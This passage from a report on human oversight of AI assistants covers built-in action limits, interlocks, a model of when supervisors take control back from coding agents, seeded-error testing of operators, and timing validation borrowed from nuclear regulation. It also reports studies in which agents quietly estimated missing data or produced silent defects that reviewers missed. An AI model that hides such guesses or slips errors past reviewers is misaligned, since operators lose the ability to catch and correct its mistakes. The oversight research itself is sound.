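2. Estimate conservatively how long the crew needs to detect the problem, diagnose it and plan a response.
3. Assume that the crew starts to act at minute 30, or later if the estimate is longer.
4. Add the time the action takes. The crew must finish before the last moment at which the safety system could start and still make the plant safe.

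Suppose a crew needs 12 minutes to diagnose a fault and 10 to carry out the action, and the last safe moment is minute 45. Under ONR's method, the crew is assumed to finish at minute 40, so the company may rely on them if it can also show that they would act reliably. If the last safe moment were minute 35, the equipment would have to act by itself, even though the crew would probably finish by minute 22. The ten-minute grid emergency would be far too short to rely on operators under this method.

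The 30 minutes is a design margin, and ONR states that it does not come from an analysis of how long operators need. It is based on the premise that people are most likely to err just after an event begins, when they are stressed, face many alarms and do not yet understand the situation. ONR accepts shorter times for some simple jobs. A crane driver, for example, is already paying attention to the load, gets a clear signal and always responds by stopping the crane.

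During the 30 minutes, operators may still start a safety system early or restore one that has failed, but the design should prevent them from disabling a correctly working system that the plant still needs. Similarly, reviewers who follow the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Guidance for Evaluation of Conformance to IEEE Std. 603* (2007) check that a protective action can run to completion once it starts.

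ANSI/ANS-58.8 is the American standard on response times for nuclear plant operators. Designers could use the first edition, ANS's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984), to decide whether an operator could start a safety system or whether the plant needed automatic protection or a redesign. The next edition, ANS's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994), gives the minimum time intervals that a plant's design must provide, and companies are not supposed to use these as actual times for procedures or training. The current edition, ANS's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), covers how to calculate, validate and track the time requirements for manual actions.

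NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) quotes a condition from the 1984 standard that applies even when operators have enough time. They may take a safety action only if one wrong manipulation would not push the plant beyond its design requirements. The grid example would fail this test even if the operator had an hour, because the area could lose both lines if the operator opened one wrong breaker.

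The same notice describes how a company can misjudge the time. Under a new procedure at the Salem nuclear plant, operators had 11.3 minutes to change the source of emergency cooling water after a small leak. The NRC found too little evidence that crews could manage this if a particular valve failed to close automatically. The crew tests had left out that failure because the plant's simulator could not model it.

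The evidence for any particular number of minutes is weaker than the reasoning behind the rule. When the NRC considered setting its own time criterion, its *Item B-17* ranked the issue using assumed rather than measured failure rates: about once in 10,000 demands for automatic controls, and about once in 100 for trained operators during the stressful early period. According to ACRS's *Proposed Resolution of Generic Issue B-17* (2000), the NRC's advisory committee objected in 1995 to settling the matter with ANSI/ANS-58.8 because the standard's technical basis was not available for review. The NRC closed the issue in 2000 without a new requirement because it judged that better training, simulators and procedures had addressed the concern. American regulators thus rely on well-prepared operators more than the precedent might suggest.

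The nuclear rule supports putting simple automatic limits around an AI assistant. It is not a reason to let the AI make the fast decisions, because the automatic systems it covers are mostly simple devices that engineers can test thoroughly. Bye (2026) points out in *AI and Operational Boundaries* that AI engineers may speak of 94% accuracy, while nuclear process control needs failure rates of around one in a million.

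### What built-in limits look like

Bye, a researcher at the Halden project in Norway, proposes limiting an AI's inputs and outputs and basing the safety claim on conventional backup systems. Nobody would then have to prove that the AI is always right. The table shows five kinds of limit for the grid assistant, assuming it can open breakers itself.

| Limit | In the grid example | What it leaves unsolved |
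|---|---|---|
| Restricted set of actions | The assistant can open twelve listed breakers and no others | The wrong breaker may be on the list |
| Independent interlock | A separate device blocks any switching that would overload a line | Line A stays overloaded |
| Rate limit | The assistant can open one breaker every ten minutes | One wrong breaker is enough to cause harm |
| Reversible steps | The assistant can make only changes that the operator can reverse within a minute | Line B may trip within that minute |
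| Safe default | If line A is still overloaded at minute six, equipment lowers a power station's output | The company has to buy dearer power elsewhere |

The interlock would have stopped the wrong proposal if it had its own data source. NRC reviewers worry that digital systems with shared databases can spread a single fault to backup equipment. If the interlock read the same outage record as the assistant, it would allow the switching. A sensor showing that line C carries no current would not depend on a log entry.

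Blocking a bad action does not reduce the load on line A, so the safe default has to be an action, in this case lowering the power station's output. That takes four minutes, so the operator can spend the first six of the ten available minutes looking for a cheaper remedy, and the area keeps its supply if the search fails.

Rate limits and reversible steps are most useful for errors that people notice late. If a coding agent can delete at most 100 customer records an hour and an engineer notices the mistake after 30 minutes, the company loses about 50 records instead of the whole database. If the system also holds deleted records for 30 days, the company can restore all of them.

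Software companies already use such limits. AWS recommends running coding agents in isolated environments, preventing them from directly changing protected versions of the code, and requiring a person's approval before release. In its guidance on approvals, AWS advises letting agents read data freely, having one reviewer approve low-risk changes, and setting stricter approval for deletions and payments. A reviewer can also approve a type of operation once and let the agent repeat it without asking. This avoids repeated requests, but the reviewer has to judge a class of actions before knowing the circumstances of any of them.

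### A model of when to take back control

Even with limits in place, someone must decide how long the AI should work alone on the tasks it is allowed to do. Yan and colleagues treat permissions and the separation of test and live systems as the first safeguards, and model the remaining decisions mathematically. In the model, a supervisor alternates between directing a project with AI help and letting the AI run it. While directing, the supervisor chooses what work to do and how much effort to spend on checking. In either mode, the supervisor also chooses how urgently to switch to the other. The aim is to maximise progress and quality, minus penalties for human work, checking, unstable results and each handover.

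The model's main idea is that errors cluster. An agent that misreads a failing test may edit the wrong file, and the misleading result then distorts its next diagnosis. Yan and colleagues represent this with a Hawkes process, in which

current error rate = baseline rate + the remaining effect of earlier errors.

For example, suppose an agent makes an average of 0.1 errors an hour when nothing has gone wrong recently, and each error raises that rate by 0.4, an increase that halves every 30 minutes. Just after an error, the rate is 0.5 an hour. It falls to 0.3 after 30 minutes and to about 0.13 after two hours. A supervisor would have good reason to check closely for the first hour and much less reason later.

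To see whether real errors follow such a pattern, Yan and colleagues examined 163 coding-agent sessions from five software projects. They fitted one model that used the history of errors and one that did not, then compared them on 78 held-back sessions containing 52 errors. The history model predicted the timing of errors better, by 10.0 units of log-likelihood (90% interval 3.0 to 17.6). The gain was modest, making the observed timing about 1.2 times as likely per error. The history model also predicted better on a second dataset of 9,017 decisions by agents doing multi-step tasks.

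The analysis was exploratory, and its error labels were provisional. It shows that recent errors help predict later ones, but not that they cause them, since a difficult stretch of work could also produce a cluster of errors.

Yan and colleagues tested the switching decisions only in a simulation, where a learned policy scored better than leaving either the human or the AI permanently in charge. Its switching decisions depended heavily on the assumed costs and risks. In runs that began under AI control, raising the fixed cost of human work from 0.75 to 1.25 times its standard value cut the human's share of the time from 76% to 14%. When errors triggered later errors half as strongly as in the standard case, the human was in charge less than 1% of the time. A company would have to measure both quantities before it could use the policy.

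The model also assumes that the supervisor sees each error promptly, that checking makes follow-on errors less likely, and that checking does not change an error's severity. Bainbridge's successors doubt the first assumption. If the operator never learns that line C is out, there is no recorded error to prompt a takeover.

The model is also unsuited to emergencies, because the supervisor sets the rate of switching but the exact moment is random. If the average wait for a takeover is five minutes, there is about a 14% chance that the wait will exceed ten minutes. Yan and colleagues say that critical incidents may need an immediate override, which their model does not include.

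### Situations that nobody foresaw

The most serious objection to built-in limits is that designers cannot foresee everything. Manheim and Homewood accept much of this objection. They say that limits can suffice without a person only if designers specify all the relevant systems and every scenario in which the limits must apply. This is routine for a fuel pump, but it is impossible for an AI whose tasks and surroundings keep changing. Even good limits can stop working when the use changes. For example, a driverless car designed for a passenger to take over in heavy rain loses that safeguard when it carries only children.

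Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, make the same point about older automation, which had to rely on people's flexible judgement when conditions went beyond its preset rules. Bye, who favours confining AI, also thinks that some design assumptions will always fail, so people must stay in the loop. He cites the Boeing 737 MAX accidents as an example of what can happen when those who believe in technology fail to consider people.

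Engineers can partly solve this by limiting outcomes instead of listing situations. Those who built the grid interlock would have needed only to know each line's rating and measure its flow, not to imagine a lost log entry. This works where harm can be defined by a few measurable quantities, as with an overloaded line. It is much harder for a coding agent, since no sensor can detect that a change to a billing program is wrong.

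ONR applies its 30-minute expectation to faults that designers analyse in advance, but not to severe accidents, where operators may have to act early. It tells inspectors to treat claims about such actions with considerable caution, because operators have met these events only in exercises and perhaps in limited simulations. Built-in limits could worsen this problem in the way Bainbridge described, by leaving operators even less practice.

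A limit can also block the right action. Suppose a hospital's backup generator fails during the emergency. Overloading line B for five minutes would keep the hospital supplied, but the interlock would prevent it. The company could let two operators override the interlock together and give the AI no way to do so, but the operators could then also override it when the line should not be overloaded. Before deciding whether to allow this, the company should estimate which mistake would be more common and which would do more harm.

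### What slower AI costs

Companies buy AI assistants partly for their speed, so every limit takes away some of what they paid for. An assistant that can open only one breaker every ten minutes can't use a remedy that requires opening two at once. The usual reply, which AWS also gives, is to restrict only the actions that could do serious harm.

Whether a limit is worthwhile then depends on whether the losses it prevents exceed the cost of the good actions it blocks. Suppose the interlock wrongly blocks 50 good switching actions a year, at $2,000 each, for a total of $100,000. If it prevents one blackout every 20 years and a blackout costs $10 million, it saves $500,000 a year on average and is clearly worth having. If a blackout costs $1 million, it saves only $50,000 a year, which is less than the cost of the blocked actions.

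Nobody can estimate costs and benefits well for rare events. When the NRC estimated that automating more operator actions would cost $72 million, it warned that a more specific analysis could change the ratio of benefit to cost by a factor of 10 to 100 in either direction. With that much uncertainty, it makes sense to set stricter limits on irreversible actions, because a company can loosen a strict limit later but may not be able to recover a database lost under a loose one.

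## Testing whether operators notice the AI's errors

Limits set in advance still leave some errors for the operator to catch, such as the AI proposing to open the wrong one of twelve permitted breakers. A company can learn how many of these errors its operators notice only by giving them errors to find and counting how many they catch. A checklist is cheaper. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes both as ways to test compliance with Article 14 of the EU AI Act. An auditor with a checklist might confirm that a stop button exists and that the operator has been told about automation bias, but a company could pass that audit even if its operators missed every error.

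### Running a seeded-error test

A *seeded error* is an error that testers deliberately place in the AI's output. For the grid assistant, a test could go as follows.

1. The testers collect realistic errors from past incidents and from faults that engineers have found in the assistant's logs. Examples are an outage record that nobody updated, two breakers with swapped labels, or a winter line rating used in summer. Absurd proposals would be too easy to catch and would inflate the score.
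2. They run each error through an independent simulation to make sure it would do harm, and write down what evidence against it the operator could find.
3. They mix the errors with correct outputs at a plausible rate, in the same layout and the same confident wording.
4. They tell operators that tests take place, but not when. Supervisors on shift shouldn't know either, because a supervisor who hovers at the wrong moment gives the test away.
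5. They record whether the operator rejects each wrong output (a hit) or accepts it (a miss), and whether the operator rejects any correct ones (false alarms). They also record the operator's reasons.
6. If the test runs in a live control room, software intercepts any seeded proposal that the operator approves, so that it never reaches a breaker, and tells the operator at once.

It is worth recording why operators reject a proposal, because someone who rejects many proposals will catch some errors by accident. A grid operator who rejects a bad switching proposal because "the assistant has been odd today" would be credited with catching the error, but would probably reject good proposals for the same reason. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by separately counting the rejections that named the actual fault. They tested five language models, rather than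 people, on auditing restaurant recommendations, and always displayed the evidence against each planted error. The models caught nearly every error and named the right fault in 98% of those cases.

### Scoring the results

Suppose the assistant produces 200 outputs, of which 10 are wrong, and the operator rejects 8 of the wrong ones and 19 of the correct ones.

| | Operator rejects | Operator accepts |
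|---|---|---|
| Wrong output (10) | 8 hits | 2 misses |
| Correct output (190) | 19 false alarms | 171 correct acceptances |

The operator rejected 8 of the 10 wrong outputs, a hit rate of 0.8, and 19 of the 190 correct outputs, a false alarm rate of 0.1. The operator therefore made the right decision on 179 of the 200 outputs, or 89.5%. A colleague who approved everything without reading it would have been right on 190, or 95%, but would have caught none of the errors. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of an operator when errors are rare.

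A hit rate alone can also mislead, because it doesn't count the correct recommendations that an operator rejects. One model that Chen and colleagues tested rejected 58% of correct recommendations, and the share rose to 96% as the accompanying account of the AI's checks grew more detailed. A grid operator who rejected recommendations that often would catch nearly every error, but the assistant would be useless.

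Signal detection theory handles this by separating how well a person can tell wrong outputs from correct ones, called *sensitivity*, from how much doubt the person needs before rejecting one, called the *criterion*. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied the theory to people who oversee AI. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, gives the usual formulas:

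sensitivity: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

criterion: c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.1) is −1.28. The operator's sensitivity is 0.84 + 1.28, or about 2.1. Someone who rejected wrong and correct outputs equally often would have a sensitivity of 0. The operator's criterion is about 0.2, which means they lean slightly towards accepting outputs.

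People with the same sensitivity can get very different results. The first three operators in this table all have a d′ of about 2.1.

| Operator | Wrong outputs rejected (of 10) | Correct outputs rejected (of 190) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant to reject | 5 | 3 | 96% |
| The operator in the example | 8 | 19 | 89.5% |
| Quick to reject | 9 | 38 | 80.5% |
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 95% |

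A company that ranked its staff by accuracy would give first place to somebody who misses half of the errors.

Which criterion is best depends on how common errors are and what each kind of mistake costs. According to *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, a person should reject an output only when the evidence is β* times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a correct one. If the values of right decisions count as part of the costs,

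β* = (correct outputs ÷ wrong outputs) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss).

With 19 correct outputs for every wrong one, and a miss 12 times as bad as a false alarm, β* is about 1.6, almost exactly the criterion of the operator in the example. If the developer improves the assistant until only one output in 1,000 is wrong, and a miss is still 12 times as bad as a false alarm, β* rises to about 83. An operator with the same sensitivity who adjusted perfectly to the new odds would catch only about 15% of the errors. A test with one error in 20 outputs could therefore give a far better result than the same operator would achieve at work, even if the operator never got tired or careless.

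### How many seeded errors are enough

Ten seeded errors are too few to measure how reliably an operator notices errors. If an operator catches 8 of the 10, the 95% confidence interval for their true detection rate is about 44% to 97%.

Operators can also get a perfect score despite a substantial miss rate. An operator who misses one error in ten has a 4% chance of catching 30 in a row (0.9^30). So if operators catch all 30 seeded errors, the company can be 95% confident only that the miss rate is below about 10%. When no errors are missed, dividing three by the number of seeded errors gives this limit approximately. Lowering it to about 1% would require operators to catch 300 seeded errors without a miss. One miss in the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

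In a small test, an operator is also more likely to have a hit rate or false-alarm rate of 0 or 1, where z is infinite and d′ has no finite value. The standard correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of errors, and adjusts the false-alarm rate the same way. An operator who catches all ten errors then gets a hit rate of 10.5/11, or about 95%.

If an operator reviews 20 proposals a day and one contains a seeded error, testing that operator on 300 errors would take 300 days. The company could finish sooner by pooling results from several operators, but a pooled score can hide a weak operator. If 30 operators each face ten errors, and 29 catch them all while one catches only five, the pooled miss rate is still under 2%. The errors also have to differ, because 300 versions of the same stale outage record would reveal little about how well operators catch swapped breaker labels.

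### Tests that make operators more alert

In experiments, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Trained radiologists and airport security officers show the same effect. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people searching for rare targets become less willing to report one, so hits and false alarms both fall. They also decide faster that nothing is there and look at fewer objects in each image. A change of criterion, like the one in the calculation above, is therefore only part of the problem.

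Seeding errors frequently makes operators more alert than they are on an ordinary shift, but seeding them at the true rate takes too long. At one error in 1,000 outputs and 20 outputs a day, seeding 300 errors would take about 41 years.

Airports face the same difficulty because real weapons rarely appear in luggage. Many use *threat image projection*, in which software inserts a prerecorded image of a gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, screeners who detect the threat learn immediately that it was a projection, and those whose monthly performance falls below a set standard must take remedial training. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* adds that projection deliberately raises the share of bags that appear to contain a threat and gives screeners feedback that real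 threats are too rare to provide.

Testing is less likely to make airport screeners unusually alert if the airport inserts fake threats into X-ray images all year round, because the tests are then part of the ordinary shift. A grid company could do the same by seeding errors permanently and at a steady rate. If it ran a two-week campaign and then stopped, the score would describe only those two weeks. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026), a commentary by a business adviser, also recommends seeding errors into reviewers' work, along with setting thresholds at which the AI must defer.

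It is less clear whether seeding makes people better at finding real errors. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* tested this in four experiments, including whether any benefit extends to targets that look different from the inserted ones. This matters for AI assistants because their next error may not resemble any in the test set. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening. A company should probably use seeding to measure how well its operators find errors, without relying on it to improve their performance.

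If the fake threats projected into baggage X-rays look artificial, screeners could learn to spot signs of fakery instead of bombs. Similarly, if a proposal with a planted error appears in a grid assistant with an odd time stamp, operators could learn to notice the time stamp instead of the error.

The comparison with airports is limited because screeners decide within seconds and each bag is separate from the next, while grid proposals are fewer and affect one another. A fictional proposal during a real emergency would also waste minutes that the operator needs, so tests of emergency decisions should be run in the simulator. The overnight review of outage requests suits seeding much better. With 500 requests a night and one seeded error in every 100, the company would reach 300 errors in 60 days.

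### People checking the work of AI agents

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest thing to a seeded-error test for production software. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that made the automatic checks fail in two, and had a silent defect that the checks missed in the other two. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%.

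In 65 of the 71 cases, operators did more than trust the checks, such as running the code or asking the agent to look it over. The problem was usually which extra step they chose. In one task, the code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not have exposed this. Testing a charge with an equal refund would have, because the balance should come to zero.

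| Stage | Cases (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the automatic checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. The breakdown is more useful than the hit rate alone because it shows that some people needed better ideas about what to test, while five misread evidence that was on the screen. Four recognized the defect but failed to fix it, so counting only successful repairs slightly underestimates how much people notice.

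Success rates ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest, a spread the researchers had not expected from their pilot. A company that chose its own seeded errors could get almost any hit rate it wanted. An assessor should ask who chose the errors and whether they did so before anyone knew how hard the errors would be for operators to notice.

The experiment also shows how testing changes behaviour. Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first three tasks and, after seeing their results, 51% in the last three. One said that failing a task had suggested "there might be a trap", which led to more thorough checking. Practice may explain part of the gain. Visible failures may also have had a brief effect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only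 six people, so the difference could easily shrink in a larger study.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) reports three studies of people checking a computer-use agent, an AI that operates a web browser on a user's behalf. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants gave the agent tasks such as working out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the twelve completed attempts at that task gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none of them reached the correct answer.

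The second study compared three ways of summarizing the agent's work. Participants recognized 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between formats, so the gap may not be due to the format alone. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

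The third study was a controlled comparison in which twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, half of them wrong. They had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely. Each participant saw four answers with the agent's ordinary record of its steps and four with a new display that linked each requirement and assumption to the evidence. Accuracy was 73% with the ordinary record and 77% with the new display.

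The averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. Accuracy rose with the new display only because false alarms fell from two to none. That change alone raises d′ from about 1.4 to 2.2, after the correction for small samples. With so few judgments, the true hit rate could be anywhere from a third to three-quarters. Participants found errors about 40 seconds faster with the new display.

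Both experiments were probably easier than real supervision in one respect, because at least half of the outputs contained an error and participants knew that judging them was part of the task. But their mistakes would harm no one, and one programmer admitted to trying less hard because the tasks felt low-stakes.

### Physicians with a failing AI

In both of those studies, the AI was about as reliable at the end as at the beginning. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026) is a randomized study of whether people notice an AI getting worse. The paper calls its 48 participants physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI that the instructions described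 as 96% accurate in validation.

The researchers had written the AI's advice themselves. It was right for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong. Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before giving their own. The other half had to answer first and could then revise their answer, a technique called *cognitive forcing* that researchers often recommend against automation bias.

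Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. There were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong in the last block, so participants were right only when they rejected its advice. The 58% is therefore also the hit rate, meaning the share of the AI's errors that participants rejected. Random guessing would have scored 50%. The last block has no false alarm rate, which is the share of correct advice that participants rejected, because none of the advice in it was correct.

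Cognitive forcing, in which participants answered before seeing the AI's answer, did not help. In the last block, these participants scored 52%, against 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Their initial answers did not become significantly less accurate over the four blocks, so some of them must have given up correct answers after seeing the AI's wrong ones. Only six of the 48 reported afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 did so when asked directly about changes.

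Schlicker and colleagues suggest two standards for successful oversight: the person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. When the AI was right 90% of the time, participants scored 81%, failing the first standard. In the other three blocks, they rejected some bad advice and scored higher than the AI, but failed the second standard by doing worse than people working alone.

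It is doubtful how far these results apply to engineering. According to NRC's *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions* (2025), results carry over to a nuclear control room most easily when the study has similar equipment, similarly trained people, similar instrumentation and similar displays. The participants, who classified heart sounds through headphones, met none of these conditions. A plant operator can compare several instruments, consult a colleague and see within minutes whether the plant responds as expected. The participants had none of that help, but unlike operators, they could replay each recording as often as they liked and had no other work. We therefore can't conclude that grid operators would miss 42% of errors, or that they would do better.

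The study still gives engineering companies reason to doubt two common assumptions. People with relevant training and the raw evidence in front of them did not reliably reject bad advice, and making them think first did not solve the problem. A company that relies on either safeguard should test it with its own operators. One weakness of the study is that the AI always got worse in the same order and within 40 recordings, much faster than most real systems would. Another is that the mismatched pictures came only in the last block, so nobody can tell how much they contributed to the result there.

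### When the operator and the AI read the same faulty sensor

The physicians could hear the heart for themselves, but operators often see a plant only through its sensors, and the AI may use the same ones. The NRC report covers ordinary digital instruments and automation rather than AI, but its simplest example illustrates this problem well.

A tank has a pipe in and a pipe out. Sensors measure the level and the outflow, and the computer calculates the inflow from those two readings. The level sensor starts to drift upwards while the real level stays the same. The screen shows a rising level, and the calculated inflow rises above the outflow. An operator who checks the level against the flows will conclude that it is really rising, because the inflow is calculated from the same faulty sensor. If the inflow had its own sensor, the screen would show a rising level with equal flows in and out,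 which is impossible, and the operator would suspect the level sensor.

Suppose an AI assistant reads the same data and recommends closing the inlet valve. Everything on the screen supports the advice, but following it could empty the tank. The operator has no independent reason to doubt it, so more vigilance or a warning about automation bias would not help. The grid operator has the same problem if the outdated record for line C feeds both the assistant and the control-room display.

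The NRC report describes an experiment by Reising and Sanderson in which 44 students ran a simulated pasteurizer and had to tell faulty sensors from faults in the process. Some used a conventional diagram and others used a graphical display that showed how the measurements related to one another. Each display came in two versions, one with a full set of sensors and one in which the computer calculated some values. Students did best with the graphical display and all the sensors, and worst with the same display and fewer sensors. Every group except the best diagnosed fewer than half of the faults correctly.

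In a study at the Halden project, two nuclear crews handled simulated accidents with missing or incorrect instrument readings. They detected the bad readings in most scenarios, though two crews are too few to establish a reliable detection rate. Typically someone pointed out a suspicious value, and the crew compared it with other instruments. Sometimes they did something that should have changed the reading, such as opening a valve, and saw that it stayed the same. Operators who can only click "accept" or "reject" on a test screen cannot check a reading this way, so they may do worse in the test than they would in a control room.

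Testers also have to decide where to plant the error. If they alter only the assistant's proposal, every other screen stays correct, and an attentive operator can find the contradiction. If they alter the outage record that feeds both the assistant and the screens, the operator may see no contradiction. A company that uses only the first method will overestimate how many errors its operators catch. For example, if four of every ten real errors came from shared data, and operators caught 90% of the others but none of these, they would catch 90% of errors in the test but 54% of real ones.

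It makes sense to run both kinds of test and report the results separately. If operators miss an error that another screen contradicted, the company can look at training, workload and layout. If nothing contradicted the error, the company needs to give them another source of evidence, such as a current sensor on line C. The NRC report recommends flagging readings that the system could not validate and showing operators which values come directly from a sensor and which the computer calculated.

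### Measuring what operators know

A miss does not reveal what the operator was thinking. To find out, researchers measure situation awareness by freezing a simulation. They stop it without warning, blank the screens and ask the operators about the state of the system, then compare the answers with what the simulator recorded. The best-known version is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique. It includes questions about present values, what they mean and what will happen next. In the grid example, these could be:

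- Which lines in this area are out of service?
- Which line has the least spare capacity?
- If line A trips now, which line will overload first?

The answers can help explain why an operator missed the error. An operator who approved the bad switching and believes that line C is in service lacked the fact needed to catch the error. One who knows that C is out either failed to connect that fact with the proposal or deferred to the assistant. Gaube and colleagues list several reasons why a person may miss a cue, including a poorly designed interface, too little time to see it, and gaps in attention, motivation or training. A better display might help the first operator but not the second.

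If researchers ask about line C just before the seeded proposal appears, they reveal where to look, so they should ask about several lines or wait until the operator has decided. Freezing works only in a simulator. It also partly measures memory, and an operator who has forgotten a value may still know exactly which screen shows it. Some researchers therefore leave the screens on and time the answers.

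Operators' confidence is a poor guide to whether they have missed an error, so asking how confident they are is no substitute for testing them, though it would be much easier. In the programming experiment, participants who had failed to fix a silent defect rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 cases. Average confidence was nearly the same for defects they fixed and defects they missed. In the computer-use study, the new display raised people's confidence in the wrong answers they accepted from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7, but did not help them catch more. Among the physicians who answered first, initial confidence fell over the session, although their unaided accuracy did not.

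Dissanayake and colleagues found it somewhat more useful to ask people how thoroughly they had checked, as long as each rating was compared with that person's usual rating. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other. They rated their checking almost one point higher, out of five, on the one they caught, but this may have been because they had found something. Participants also spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went into fixing the code. A company could still watch for operators whose checking time drops well below their own average, and test them sooner.

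## Testing whether operators can act in time

An operator can notice an AI assistant's error and still be too late to stop it. If a grid operator has ten minutes to act and realizes at minute nine that the assistant's switching proposal is wrong, one minute remains to find a safe remedy and carry it out. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has a method for checking beforehand whether crews will be fast enough, and much of it would apply to AI assistants.

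### Time available and time required

*Time available* is the interval between the first sign of trouble and the moment when intervention can no longer prevent the harm. *Time required* is how long operators need to notice, diagnose, decide and act. Intervention can work only if the time available is longer than the time required.

Engineers estimate time available from the behaviour of the equipment. In the grid example, they would calculate how long line A can carry the overload before its protection trips it. They estimate time required by dividing the operators' response into steps. Suppose the grid company arrives at these figures, which are invented:

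| Step | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Read the alarm and the assistant's proposal | 1 |
| Check the proposal against the outage list and reject it | 1.5 |
| Find another remedy and simulate it | 2.5 |
| Open the right breaker and confirm that the load on line A falls | 1 |
| Total | 6 |

NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions*, a 2006 draft guide on responding to fires in nuclear plants, measures time from when operators receive a cue to act. An overload sets off an alarm, but the only cue to an AI's error may be the proposal itself. Operators may also have less time to stop the error than to relieve the overload. They have ten minutes to relieve line A, but if the assistant will open the breaker in two minutes unless the operator objects, the operator must reject the proposal before then. By the estimates above, reading and rejecting it takes two and a half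 minutes, so the company could pass a ten-minute test even though its operators are too slow to use their veto.

The guide also distinguishes feasible actions from reliable ones. An action is feasible if a crew can complete it in time, and reliable if different crews can do so repeatedly, under somewhat varying conditions, with a high success rate. A crew that succeeds once in three attempts has shown only that the action is feasible, as has a vendor's demonstration in which one skilled operator rejects a bad proposal in three minutes.

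Operators can save time on diagnosis if they know beforehand what to do. In a fire, nuclear crews take some protective actions as soon as they know where the fire is, without waiting for signs that equipment is failing. A grid company could similarly have operators run every emergency proposal through an independent simulation, whether or not it looks suspicious.

### The NRC's four phases

The NRC's *Human Factors Engineering* (2016), chapter 18 of the plan that NRC staff use to review licence applications, sets out four phases for judging whether a plant can rely on a manual action. A company may use another method if it explains why that method is acceptable.

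In the *analysis* phase, the company documents the time available and estimates the time required, including diagnosis, communication and any walking to equipment. It must assume the smallest crew the plant's rules allow. Estimates can come from interviews, past events, mock-ups, computer models of behaviour or expert panels, though the NRC warns that expert judgement may be biased. The response times in the 1994 edition of ANSI/ANS-58.8 are another possible source, but they were validated using analogue controls, so the NRC cautions that they may be inaccurate for digital ones. An AI assistant that proposes whole remedies changes the operator's work more than a new screen does, so older figures are even less reliable for it.

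The company then adds a margin. The NRC accepts a margin equal to the longest time needed to recover from any single plausible operator error. In the grid control room, that error might be selecting the wrong substation, which takes two minutes to notice and correct. The NRC's *Crediting of Operator Actions in Place of Automatic Actions* (1997), the notice on the Salem plant described earlier, shows why a margin is necessary. The company running Salem had left a valve failure out of its crew tests and had also not considered how operators' mistakes could lengthen the response.

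In the *preliminary validation* phase, people who did not do the analysis check it, for example by walking through the steps at a mock-up or trying them on a partial simulator. If the time available exceeds the time required by less than 30 minutes, the NRC reviews the action more closely and expects it to be validated by at least two methods. In the grid example, the difference is four minutes. If the operators cannot act in time, the company should consider automating the action.

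The third phase, *integrated system validation*, times real crews in a simulator.

In the next stage, *long-term monitoring*, the company must track whether operators can still perform the action, and it must control any changes to the plant, procedures or training that might slow them down. It does not have to repeat the whole validation regularly. A company should treat an update to an AI assistant as such a change. If the new version displays its proposal 90 seconds later, or no longer lists the outage records it used, the crews' earlier times may not apply.

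### The two timing tests

The NRC applies two tests to the times from the simulator:

- The crews' mean time must not exceed the estimated time required.
- Every crew's time, plus the margin, must be less than the time available.

In the grid example, the time available is 10 minutes, the estimated time required is 6 minutes and the margin is 2 minutes. The table shows two possible sets of results from four crews. Like the example, these results are invented.

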